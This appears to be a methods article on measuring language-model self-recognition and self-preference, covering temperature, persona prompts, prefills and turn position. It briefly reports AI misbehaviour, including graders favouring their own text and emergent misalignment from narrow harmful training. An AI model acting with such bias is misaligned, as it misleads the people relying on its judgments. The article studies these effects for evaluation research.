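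The collapse is also weak evidence that the model can detect how its text was sampled, because a model that labeled any garbled text as not its own would produce the same drop. To test whether temperature affects how well the model distinguishes authors, the experimenter also needs other models' summaries sampled at the same temperatures.

### Entropy drifts over a passage

Temperature affects the model's later predictions as well as the individual draws, because each sampled token changes the predictions that follow. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 web texts at each of several temperatures and recorded the entropy at every position. Entropy fell over the passage at low temperatures, stayed roughly level at temperature 1 and rose at a high temperature.

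In a more controlled experiment, they fixed the context, appended one token from a chosen rank in the model's predictions, and measured how the entropy changed. If H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprisal and H′ is the entropy after it, their results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for the base model and the chat model. The intercept β was close to zero for both models on web text, but strongly negative at the start of the chat model's replies. Entropy therefore tends to fall in a reply even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

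This relation explains the drift. At temperature 1, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero. In the three-token example, (S − H)/H averages −0.56 for greedy text, −0.39 at temperature 0.5 and +0.36 at temperature 2. Each unusually predictable token makes the model more certain, which makes the next token more predictable too. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) shows one continuation of "The cat" that becomes repetitive as its entropy collapses and another that turns into gibberish as its entropy climbs.

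Researchers disagree about what happens at temperature 1. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that entropy rises over the course of model-generated text, while the same models' average surprisal on human text stays constant or falls slightly. It averaged over 5,000 examples, so a slow rise would be much easier to see there than in G. and Lindsey's 20 continuations. The two studies also used different models, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

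A low-temperature text is a run of unsurprising tokens, so an evaluator's entropy should also fall when it reads one. Low entropy on a model's own text can therefore come partly from the sampling temperature. The gap in surprisal between greedy and sampled text may also grow with length, so an experimenter should compare surprisal at the beginning and end of the texts as well as the overall average.

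### How a temperature mismatch imitates self-recognition

Suppose the experimenter samples the evaluator's own text greedily and the comparison text at temperature 1. In the three-token example, own text averages 0.36 nats and comparison text about 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A rule that labels every text below 0.58 nats as the evaluator's own would be right almost every time. It would work just as well if both texts came from the same weights, because it separates texts by sampling temperature rather than by author.

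Smaller mismatches also matter. Sampling the example distribution at temperature 0.9 instead of 1 creates a divergence of about 0.003 nats per token. By the formula above, this raises the ceiling on recognition accuracy for 100 tokens from 50% to 69%.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, show how strongly temperature can affect a method that relies on predictability. They took 2,000 human texts and had Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each under 37 decoding settings. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. The model's texts averaged 2.6 at temperature 0.5, 38 at temperature 1 and 612 at temperature 1.1.

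They then ran Binoculars, a detector that compares how surprising a text is with how surprising two related models would expect it to be. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. The AUROC was 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and 0.94 at 0.9, but it fell to 0.02 at 1.1, where the detector nearly always ranked the machine texts as more human than the human texts. One of the two models inside the detector was Llama-3.2-3B itself, so the test resembles a model trying to recognise its own text by its predictability.

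Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier on text sampled below temperature 1. It was 95% accurate on such text, but only 63% accurate on text sampled above 1. Training on a mixture of settings raised accuracy to at least 95% in every group. An evaluator fine-tuned to recognise its own text at one temperature could have the same weakness, although these classifiers were separate, smaller models that only had to distinguish machine text from human text.

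In the news-summary study by Panickssery and colleagues, all the models generated text at temperature zero, so comparisons between models were matched in nominal temperature. The human summaries had no such setting, and human writing usually looks more like text sampled near temperature 1. Greedy decoding could therefore explain part of the models' success at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones. The evidence that evaluators use this cue is mixed, since perplexity hardly predicted the model's answers in Ackerman and Panickssery's study.

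Sampling the evaluator's own text and the competing text at different temperatures can also produce what looks like self-preference, because one text may be better written than the other. Ahmed and Singh describe earlier findings that people's ratings of a text rise with its probability up to a point and then fall.

### Estimating a text's temperature

An experimenter with access to the generator's probabilities can often recover the temperature from the text. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, chooses the temperature that makes the observed tokens most probable. At that temperature, the logits of the observed tokens add up to their expected total under the model. In the three-token example, an average surprisal of 0.49 nats gives an estimate of 0.5, and 0.80 nats gives an estimate of 1.

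Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on small and medium-sized models from several families. Each model wrote ten 200-token texts at every temperature from almost 0 to 2.4, in steps of 0.1. When the same model wrote the text and estimated its temperature, the estimate was usually close, except at both ends of the range. At low temperatures the method fails because several settings produce the same text. Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for the errors at high temperatures.

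Estimates made with a different model were less reliable. Models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably well, and did best within their own family. Some post-trained models consistently overestimated the temperature, which Mikhaylovskiy attributes to their narrower distributions. A narrower distribution makes another author's ordinary word choices look like the result of a high temperature. For some pairs involving Gemma or Phi models, the true and estimated temperatures were almost unrelated.

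Mikhaylovskiy also used Qwen3 14B Base to estimate the temperature of mostly human-written collections, with 300 texts from each. The averages ranged from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for news articles and jokes. These values are relative to one model, so they are not temperatures of the human authors themselves, but they can show how far greedy summaries are from human news writing.

Longer texts give more precise estimates of the temperature. With 100 tokens from the three-token example, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a single text of that length cannot distinguish a temperature of 0.9 from 1. With 3,000 tokens, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03. More sharply peaked distributions need more text, because most of the sampled tokens would be the same at any moderate temperature.

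### Asking a model for its own temperature

A model does not receive its sampling temperature as an input, so it can only infer it from what it has written. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. When they asked the model directly for its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. The model answered "low" after writing a plain fact about elephants at temperature 0.5, and "high" after writing a strange sentence about stampeding hordes at 1.5.

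Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They offer the examples as a conceptual argument and note that the model's judgment was sometimes wrong.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether two GPT and two Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

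Song and colleagues then compared a model's report of its own temperature with the judgments of models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. Neither was more accurate than chance, and models did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences. This is good evidence that the models were judging style. It also means an evaluator might treat an unusual prompt and a high temperature as the same cue, even though an experimenter records them as separate settings.

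### The evaluator has a temperature of its own

The generator's temperature changes the text being judged, while the evaluator's temperature changes how its judgment is sampled as an answer. Suppose an evaluator gives "Me" a probability of 0.60 for its own text and 0.55 for another model's. Recording these probabilities shows a difference of 0.05, but recording the greedy answers shows none, because the evaluator answers "Me" for both texts. A high temperature also makes the sampled answers reflect clear judgments less reliably. At temperature 2, an answer with a probability of 0.9 appears only 75% of the time.

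Temperature slightly complicates Song and colleagues' comparison. The models that judged finished sentences answered at temperature zero, while those that reported on their own sentences wrote the sentence, the reasoning and the verdict at the temperature under test. High-temperature noise in the reasoning could have hidden some of the models' ability to report on their own sentences. But it cannot explain why, when models judged finished sentences, the model that had written them had no advantage.

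The generator and evaluator do not need to use the same temperature. The simplest procedure is to record the evaluator's probabilities for the possible answers at temperature 1. If a commercial service returns only sampled answers, the experimenter should ask each question several times and state the temperature.

### Greedy text, a default, a spread or matched surprisal

Using only greedy text requires just one text per prompt and is fairly easy to reproduce. A positive result shows that the evaluator can distinguish its greedy text from the comparison texts, but is only weak evidence about the text it would write at temperature 1. A null result is limited in the same way, and could also arise because several models give the same obvious answer. Greedy decoding also prevents researchers from using a second sample from the same model as a control, because it would normally be identical to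 the first.

For a study of bias in a working grading system, the best temperature is the one at which people use the generator. A positive result then applies to the text the grader will score, and a null result is reassuring only for that setting. Two models at their defaults may still not be fairly matched, because defaults and permitted ranges vary between companies and a default may include other decoding rules. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, top-p sampling at 0.9 reduced the average perplexity from 38 to 10, about as much as lowering the temperature to 0.9.

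An experimenter can sample every generator at the same few temperatures, such as 0, 0.7 and 1, and analyse each temperature separately. If the evaluator distinguishes its own text at every temperature, the result supports a claim about text from the same weights across that range. If it identifies low-temperature text as its own and rejects high-temperature text, regardless of which model wrote it, it is responding to predictability or coherence. A null result at only one temperature shows that the ability depends on temperature, provided the text there is still readable. This design needs more text than the others because each temperature requires enough samples for a separate estimate.

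The experimenter can also match surprisal by adjusting the temperatures, or selecting texts, until the evaluator's own texts and the other texts have the same average surprisal under the evaluator. If the evaluator still prefers its own texts, it is using something besides average predictability. A null result is harder to interpret. Text is often more predictable to a model because the model wrote it, so matching removes evidence of authorship along with the confound. Selecting texts also favours the evaluator's most surprising texts and the most predictable of the other texts, which may not be typical of either source.

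For studying a model's ordinary writing, it is usually best to start by sampling all generators at the same stated temperature, with the same top-p and top-k rules. If the result is positive, a smaller set of texts matched for surprisal can test whether predictability explains it.

### Put the same model on both sides

The most direct way to check whether a temperature mismatch affects the evaluator's choices is to give it two of its own texts, one sampled at the temperature used for its own text in the main experiment and the other at the temperature used for the comparison text. Both come from the same weights, prompt and system prompt, so they are equally the model's own. If the evaluator consistently chooses the text from one temperature, in both orders of presentation, it is using a cue that researchers could mistake for self-recognition in the main experiment.

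Suppose an evaluator picks its own greedy summaries over a rival's temperature-1 summaries in 80% of pairs. If it also picks its own greedy summaries over its own temperature-1 summaries in 75% of pairs, temperature alone could account for most of the result. The experimenter should then repeat the comparison with the rival sampled greedily too. The same check works for self-preference, where the evaluator is asked which text is better, and for individual presentation, where the experimenter compares P(Me) at the two temperatures.

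This check needs no access to the model's probabilities. When they are available, the experimenter should also estimate each batch's temperature from the probabilities of the model that generated it, with the original prompt in the context. An unexpected estimate can reveal a hidden top-p rule or a service that ignored the requested temperature. A simpler alternative is to average S − H under the generator's probabilities. The average should be close to zero for text sampled at temperature 1, negative for lower temperatures and positive for higher ones. Under the evaluator's probabilities, a positive average could mean either a higher temperature or a different author.

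## Choose the system prompt and the rest of the context

A model's predictions depend on its context, and temperature only sharpens or flattens them. Experimenters can change the context most drastically through the system prompt, by telling the model to write as a pirate, for example. A chat model with no such instruction writes as the Assistant. If the model writes a news summary as a pirate and later reads it as the Assistant, the summary is still same-weights text. But it is not the Assistant's own text under a definition based on likely output, because the Assistant would almost never have written it.

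### One model in 23 roles

G. tested which texts a model claims when its persona changes. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 CNN/DailyMail articles under each of 22 system prompts of the form "You are {persona}", at a temperature of 0.7. The personas included a librarian, a professor, a robot, a teenager, a samurai, a dragon, a pirate and Shakespeare. The same model then judged the summaries under each of the 22 persona prompts and as the unmodified Assistant. This gives a claim rate for each of the 506 combinations of 23 evaluators and 22 generators.

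The Assistant's claim rate depended heavily on the persona that wrote the text. In a first panel of ten personas, it ranged from 0.89 for text the model wrote as a librarian to 0.05 for text it wrote as a pirate. The librarian prompt made almost no difference, since the Assistant claimed its own plain summaries at about the same rate.

When the evaluator and generator had the same persona, the claim rate averaged 0.78. For every generator, the evaluator with the matching persona claimed the text more often than any other evaluator did. This compares different evaluators on the same text, so it does not mean that each evaluator claimed its own text more often than any other text.

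In the other combinations, the personas mostly fell into two groups. The Assistant, librarian, professor, robot, academic, alien, philosopher and teenager tended to claim one another's summaries. So did the poet, pirate, dragon, samurai, wizard, valley girl and Shakespeare. Claim rates between the two groups were close to zero.

Within the second group, the rates could change greatly when two personas swapped roles:

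| Persona that wrote the text | Persona that judged it | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.97 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.30 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.96 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.18 |

The pirate evaluator claimed nearly all the dragon's summaries, while the dragon evaluator rejected most of the pirate's. (G. writes the generator first, so Ev(dragon; pirate) is the rate at which the pirate claims dragon text.) Similarity between the two styles cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Some evaluators may be readier to claim any text, but that is not enough to explain the results either, because the dragon evaluator claimed 96% of one persona's text and 30% of another's.

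Every summary in the matrix came from the same weights. If "own" means written by the same weights, the correct answer is always "Me", and the Assistant is wrong to reject nearly all the pirate's summaries. If "own" means written under the same sampling setting, the pirate evaluator is wrong to claim the dragon's. The matrix shows which summaries the model treats as its own in each role, but it doesn't test whether a pirate-prompted Llama could tell its summaries from those of a pirate-prompted Qwen.

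### Predicting the Assistant's answers

G. found that the Assistant tended to reject text that left it much less certain than the persona that wrote it. The measure is the entropy gap:

ΔH = H_Assistant(text) − H_persona(text)

Each H is the model's average entropy per token as it reads the summary inside the recognition question, first with the Assistant's prompt and then with the persona's. Across the 22 personas, the gap between the two had a correlation of −0.81 with the Assistant's claim rate, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in that rate. In the panel of ten, the correlation was −0.88.

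G. describes this entropy as how surprised the model is, but entropy and surprisal can differ widely. If the Assistant gives "The" a probability of 0.99 and "Arr" the remaining 0.01, and the summary starts with "Arr", the entropy at that point is only 0.06 nats but the surprisal is 4.6 nats. The entropy gap measures how uncertain the persona's text makes the Assistant, so it may miss places where the Assistant was confident and wrong.

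For a third measure, G. averaged the model's internal activity under each system prompt at layer 5 of 80 and calculated each persona's distance from the Assistant. This distance correlated at −0.88 with the Assistant's claim rate and at +0.66 with the entropy gap. All three measures appear to reflect how distinctive the persona is, so the result is hard to interpret causally. Almost any measure of theatrical language might predict the claim rate about as well.

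Independent evidence suggests that the Assistant has a distinct place among a model's personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how strongly a model is operating as its default Assistant. Pushing the activity along this direction, away from the Assistant, made the models more likely to identify as other entities.

### Why the rule fails for a pirate

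The obvious way to extend the entropy gap to other evaluators is to replace the Assistant with whichever persona is judging:

ΔH = H_evaluator(text) − H_generator(text)

This worked for evaluators close to the Assistant, with correlations of −0.81 for the professor, −0.80 for the academic and −0.76 for the librarian. It predicted little for distinctive evaluators such as the pirate, dragon and Shakespeare. One likely reason is that the evaluator's context does not identify the generator. A pirate-prompted model, for example, has no information in its context about how a dragon-prompted model would have read the text.

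A different comparison worked better for these evaluators:

ΔH_A = H_Assistant(text) − H_evaluator(text)

ΔH_A is large when the evaluator's prompt makes the model more certain about the text than the default prompt does. A pirate prompt may well help the model predict a dragon's theatrical prose. If it does, ΔH_A is positive and the pirate should claim the text. The same prompt would hardly help with a professor's summary, which the Assistant already predicts well.

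To check whether the Assistant was special as a reference, G. replaced it in this formula with each of the other 22 personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the Assistant ranked among the three best references out of 23. For evaluators similar to the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. These low ranks are partly a result of the formula, because a similar evaluator has nearly the same entropies as the Assistant and the difference between them is mostly noise. When the Assistant itself is the evaluator, ΔH_A is exactly zero for every text.

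The evidence for the Assistant's special role is moderate. As evaluators became more distinctive, ΔH_A predicted their claims better (a correlation of +0.54) and the evaluator's own entropy predicted them less well (−0.45). With only 22 evaluators, a correlation as strong as −0.45 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. G. also predicted each evaluator's claim rates from a rule fitted to the other evaluators. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.47, and the typical error was 22% smaller than from always guessing the average.

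### The likelihood-ratio reading

G. suggests that the model may be carrying out something like a statistical test between two possible authors. The test would depend on the log-likelihood ratio,

log q_persona(x) − log q_Assistant(x)

where q_persona(x) is the probability of the whole text x under the persona's system prompt and q_Assistant(x) is its probability under the default one. Suppose a pirate summary of 25 tokens has an average surprisal of 0.5 nats under the pirate prompt and 1.5 under the Assistant's. The ratio is 25 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 25 nats, so the pirate prompt makes the text about 70 billion times as probable.

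For text sampled from the persona at temperature 1, this ratio averages to the KL divergence in the formula for the ceiling on recognition. At 25 nats, the formula sets no limit on recognition. An outside reader could distinguish such a model's pirate text from its Assistant text almost perfectly, although both come from the same weights.

Under the proposed test, a persona's claim would follow Bayes' rule:

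P(Me) / (1 − P(Me)) = prior odds × q_evaluator(x) / q_Assistant(x)

The prior odds are the odds the model assigned, before reading the text, to having written it. The Assistant appears in the denominator because, G. argues, it is the only alternative author the model can access. A persona prompt shifts the model's internal activity away from the Assistant's, so the model can still access the Assistant, but nothing in the context specifies the dragon or whoever else wrote the text.

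G. labels this account speculative and did not test it directly. The account also has a gap in the case with the clearest data, when the Assistant is the evaluator. Both probabilities in the formula are then the same, so the test cannot distinguish between any two texts. G. explains these judgments by comparing the Assistant's predictions with those of the persona that wrote the text, but the argument about pirates depends on the model having no access to that persona. The base model did not work as a substitute reference either, ranking between 11th and 19th for evaluators similar to the Assistant.

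A simpler account also fits much of the matrix. A model told that it is a pirate, then asked whether it wrote a text, may check whether the text sounds like a pirate, without comparing probabilities. An experimenter could test this by leaving the model in its default role and asking whether a pirate would have written the text. If the answers match those of the pirate evaluator, the model is applying a description of pirates, and asking whether "you" wrote the text makes no difference.

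### The mismatch fades as the model reads

The default prompt's disadvantage on persona text is greatest at the start of a reply. G. asked the Llama model what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, using prompts that made it a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then measured the surprisal of each reply under the prompt that produced it and under the default prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high under the default prompt as under the persona prompt. By token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably.

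G. interprets this as the model gradually inferring which character is speaking. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* supports the general idea, arguing that language models infer the process behind a text from their context and then act on personas consistent with it. But G. plotted a running average from the first token, so a few very surprising words at the start would produce the same falling curve even if the gap stayed constant afterwards.

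The first token's surprisal is also suspiciously high, at between 15 and 22 nats under both prompts. A formatting difference between writing and rereading, such as a missing line break, is a more likely cause than G.'s explanation, which is that a reply can begin in many ways. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its entropy can't exceed 11.8 nats, and a token with a surprisal of 15 nats has about a one in three million chance of being sampled. The problem raised both curves, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it is another reason to repeat the measurement with more than three personas and one question.

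If the effect holds up, short texts such as the one-sentence summaries in the matrix exaggerate the mismatch between prompts, because they end before the model has had much chance to adjust. In a text of several paragraphs, the Assistant might predict the later paragraphs almost as well as the persona does, though it might still be no more likely to identify them as its own.

### Five models in one persona, and one model in eight

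Giving different models the same persona can show whether their weights still make their text distinguishable. G. and Lindsey repeated their five-model experiment with every model told to be a pirate, then a scientist. In both cases, each model still had its lowest average entropy on its own text. With the pirate prompt, Llama's predictions were more certain on its own text than on Qwen's, and Qwen's were more certain on its own text than on Llama's.

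The next experiment used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with eight personas as generators and evaluators. Entropy was lowest when both personas were the Assistant, slightly higher when both were the same other persona, and higher still when the two differed. Text from another model also raised entropy, by an amount that depended on the models. Matching personas had a much weaker effect in the base model.

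These results suggest that the weights and the system prompt both matter, and that the default Assistant has an additional advantage. G. and Lindsey think familiarity from training may explain this advantage, since post-training concentrates on that character. But as in the original five-model experiment, they measured only entropy and did not ask the models which text they had written.

Classifier results are further evidence that a text's source can still be identified after the prompt changes. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of five model families wrote a text of roughly 90 to 220 words. They then tested the classifiers on two new kinds of writing, patents and Stack Exchange posts, which the models wrote under persona-based system prompts. The best classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 98.0%, where chance is 20%.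 Because the kind of writing and the prompt changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

Some methods that rely on how predictable a text is did much worse. Sniffer, which compares predictability measurements from several models, fell from 76.0% to 64.5%. An evaluator that recognises its own text by predictability might struggle similarly when the prompt changes, even though the text still contains enough evidence of its source.

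### The model's own words after another prompt

A model's own words can also become unfamiliar text when the user's request changes. G. and Lindsey showed this with eight pairs of requests. One request in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They took the first few words of the model's temperature-zero answer to the specific request, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of a model's reply for the model to continue. The prefill followed either the specific request or the open one.

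After the specific request, the words were on-policy, meaning the model had sampled them in that very context. After the open request they were not, although the weights and the words were the same. The chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open request in all eight pairs. The base model showed the reverse. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for the chat model, but the figure's caption and the discussion agree on this one.)

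G. and Lindsey attribute the increase to a commitment the model made earlier. In 50 replies to each open request, the chat model concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model did, so it seems to choose a topic before writing its first word. A prefill about haggis conflicts with that choice. However, the two conditions differ in the request as well as in whether the prefill fits it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. A better test would compare two prefills after the same open request, one on the topic the model usually chooses and one on another topic.

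The researchers also told the model that its reply might have a prefill and asked whether it did. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored internal information about the open request with that from the specific one. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight topics, the reverse replacement could make the model report a prefill where there was none. The model's answer thus depended on whether the reply matched what the request had set it up to write.

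*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports that models check their output against earlier intentions, and suggests that this could explain self-recognition. The check could explain self-recognition only while the original request is still in the context. A recognition test in a new session removes both the request and the intention.

### Show the evaluator the task, or hide it

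An evaluator that knows the original task can compare a text with what it would have written. Ackerman and Panickssery usually included the source article and the writer's instructions so that the model could consider which facts it would have chosen as well as its style. Without this context, the model's accuracy on two of the three summarisation collections was 53.2% and 52.2%, neither clearly different from chance. It still reached 62.3% on longer answers to Quora questions when the questions were removed.

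Without the article and instructions, the model scored below chance on the XSUM summaries. This suggests that it responded to some difference between the texts but labeled the human sentences as its own more often than not. Adding them to the context reversed this tendency.

The same method can separate knowing about a persona from adopting it. Suppose the model wrote its summaries as a pirate. The experimenter can keep the default system prompt for the evaluator and state in the question that all the authors were told to write as pirates. If the Assistant then distinguishes its own pirate text from other models' pirate text, it could already recognise its text but had no reason to consider that it might have written as a pirate. The information must apply equally to every text, or it gives away the answer.

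### Leaving the system prompt empty

If an experimenter omits the system prompt, the software may add one. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that Qwen2.5 receives a prompt beginning "You are Qwen" when the user supplies none. They found that removing such a line greatly reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They did not test how the line affects self-recognition, and naming the model in the prompt raises other problems. But if an experiment supplies no system prompt, and Qwen gets the default one while another model gets none, it is comparing the models in different settings.

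Experimenters should save and report the complete text the model receives, including anything the chat template adds. An explicit neutral system prompt, the same for every model, is usually easier to reproduce than an empty one.

A model's persona can also change during a conversation, even if the system prompt stays the same. *The Assistant Axis* describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress. A judge that has been through a long conversation may no longer be reading as the Assistant. Starting each judgment in a new session avoids this problem.

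### Match the prompts or cross them

Writing and judging are different tasks, so their contexts always differ. Even in the news-summary study by Panickssery and colleagues, the writer and the judge had different system prompts. Both prompts probably keep the model close to the Assistant persona, so the librarian result suggests that this small mismatch has little effect.

Which system prompts to use depends on whether the claim is about style, weights or the Assistant character:

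| Own text | Evaluator | Comparison text | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written under a neutral prompt | Same neutral prompt | Other models, same prompt | The model recognises its default style |
| Written with no system prompt | No system prompt | Other models, also with none | The same, provided the template adds nothing |
| Written in a persona | Same persona | Other models in that persona | The weights leave a recognisable trace in a shared persona |
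| Written in a persona | The Assistant | Other models in that persona | The model recognises text from its weights across a change of character |
| Written as the Assistant | The Assistant | The same model in a persona | The model identifies with the Assistant character rather than with its weights |

In the third and fourth designs, every model must write in the same persona. If only the evaluator's own model writes as a pirate, the evaluator can identify its text by looking for pirate speech. Even with a shared persona, success in the third design shows only that some regularity in the text survives the persona and that the evaluator associates that regularity with itself, not that the model knows anything about its weights. Using several personas, including a few very different from the Assistant, makes it less likely that the regularity is specific to one role.

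The last design is the right choice for testing whether the Assistant regards text from another persona as its own, and the Assistant's claim rates in G.'s matrix are the best available example. The design includes no other model, so it can't show whether the Assistant recognises another model's text.

An experiment on self-preference in a working grading system should use that system's actual prompts and temperature. A grader told to be a strict examiner already has a persona, and the writer may have had quite different instructions. Different prompts for the grader and writer are therefore the realistic case, but the measured bias then applies only to that pair of prompts. G.'s experiments tested only judgments of authorship, so they do not show whether a judge with a pirate prompt would also give pirate text higher scores.

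### A null result under crossed prompts

An evaluator that rejects everything written in an unfamiliar voice can appear to have no self-recognition. The following claim rates are invented for illustration. In each row, the evaluator's model and a rival both write in the persona shown:

| Written as | Judged as | Claim rate on own text | Claim rate on rival's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
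| Assistant | Assistant | 0.86 | 0.40 | 73% |
| Pirate | Assistant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Pirate | Pirate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% |

Accuracy here is the average of the claim rate on the model's own text and the denial rate on the rival's. In the second row, the Assistant denied writing anything that sounded like a pirate, so differences between the two authors hardly affected its answers. A researcher who ran only that row would report that the model cannot recognise its own text. The other rows show that it can, and that even its pirate text contains a cue it can use.

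Mixing personas within a row can lower accuracy even further. If the model's own text is in pirate style and the rival's is in plain style, the claim rates are 0.05 and 0.40, and accuracy falls to 32.5%. This would look like systematic confusion about authorship, but the evaluator was only separating pirate text from plain text.

The same ambiguity can arise without personas. *Know Thyself?* found that most models rarely answered "yes" when asked whether they had written a text, and concluded that they either cannot recognise their text or refuse to admit that they might have written it. A low rate of "yes" answers is consistent with both of these very different explanations.

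Paired presentation helps because the evaluator has to choose one of the two pirate texts instead of rejecting both. With individual presentation, the experimenter should compare the odds of "Me" as well as the probabilities. Claim rates of 0.05 and 0.02 look almost equal, but their odds differ by a factor of about 2.6, which could reflect a consistent preference even though both rates are low.

The experimenter can also ask about the author in the third person. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the developer and model behind a single story, news article or op-ed, with no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight developers. An evaluator that names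 its own model as the author of a pirate text, but answers "no" when asked "did you write this?", has identified the source without recognizing it as itself. The experimenter would first have to check that models are similarly accurate on text written in character.

If the evaluator fails with matched prompts, in pairs and in the third person as well, the null result is much stronger. A classifier like those of Ko and colleagues can then help show whether the failure comes from the evaluator or from the texts.

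## Separate writing a text from being presented as its author

A text can be a model's own by origin, because the model generated it; by position, because it appears in the assistant's turn of a chat, where the model's replies normally go; or by label, because the prompt includes the words "you wrote this". An experimenter can separate these when showing a text to the evaluator, either by pasting another author's essay into the assistant's turn or by attaching a false label.

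Many experiments change both who wrote a text and whose turn it appears in. G. and Lindsey first measured entropy in conversations between five chat models and a small Qwen model that played the user. Each chat model's predictions were more certain in the assistant's turns than in the user's. But the chat model had also written the assistant's turns, while Qwen had written the user's, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the author or the position lowered the entropy.

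### Cross origin with presentation

The remedy is to show every text in every presentation. The following average ratings, out of 10, are invented for illustration:

| | In the user's turn | In the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Own text | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Another model's text | 6.0 | 7.0 |

An experiment that compared only own text in the assistant's turn with a rival's text in the user's turn would find a gap of 2.0 points and might call it self-preference. The full table splits the gap into parts. Own text scores 0.5 points higher when both texts are in the user's turn. Moving the rival's text into the assistant's turn adds 1.0 point, although the model did not write it. The remaining 0.5 is the interaction, which is the extra benefit that own text gets from the move:

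interaction = [m(own, assistant) − m(own, user)] − [m(other, assistant) − m(other, user)]

where m is the average rating. To study labels as well, the experimenter can show the same texts in the user's turn with the label "you wrote this" and again with "another model wrote this". Two origins and four presentations make eight conditions.

A model works from the tokens in its context, so if an experimenter pastes a text into the assistant's turn after the original request, the model receives essentially the same input as if it had just generated that text. Any difference in how the model responds to its own text and to other text in that turn must come from the texts themselves. Models that reason before answering are an exception, because the pasted version may lack the reasoning.

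### The same answers in three formats

G. and Lindsey separated who wrote a text from where it appears by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the answers from their five-model experiment in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and in plain text with no chat template. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and it was lower in the assistant's turn than in the other two. In the base model, the format made only a modest difference.

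G. and Lindsey conclude that self-written text and assistant formatting independently lower entropy. The two effects don't simply add up, because the entropy gap between the model's own answers and others' was largest in the assistant's turn. The effect of formatting can be explained without authorship, since post-training typically teaches a model to produce only the assistant's side of a conversation, which gives it far more practice at predicting text there.

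The evidence about origin is strongest for the assistant's turn, because only in that format did all five models read one another's answers. In the other two formats, Llama's answers might just have been easier to predict. But G. and Lindsey report a gap in every format for a group of three models of about 70 billion parameters, which makes that explanation less likely.

Two experiments on the same model could reach opposite conclusions if they placed the text in different turns. After the first stage of post-training, OLMo-3 32B had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when the text was in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy on its own text in the other two formats. The next stage, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made entropy lower on its own text in all three formats. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers,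 widened the gap, mostly outside the assistant's turn. These results come from one model family.

### Entropy and the model's verdict

A model's low entropy on its own text is implicit recognition, since the experimenter never asks who wrote the text. A claim of authorship, or a verdict that a reply contains a prefill, is explicit recognition. G. and Lindsey found that the prefill verdict in their experiments used a different mechanism from the entropy effect, which is evidence against treating implicit and explicit recognition as one ability measured in two ways.

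Replacing the model's stored information about the request could change that verdict even when the replacement came after the reply was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. So the model compared the reply with the stored request only when it had to answer, rather than relying on a judgment it had formed while reading.

G. and Lindsey then divided the effect of the replacement into the part that lay along the directions in the model's internal activity that track entropy and surprise, and the rest. Adding only the entropy and surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect.

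An experimenter should report entropy and explicit answers as separate results, because a model can have low entropy on its own text and still fail to say that it wrote it. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models struggled to identify their own text when shown one text at a time, even though their internal activity differed between their own text and other text. That difference could reflect style alone, so it doesn't prove that the models represented the text as their own.

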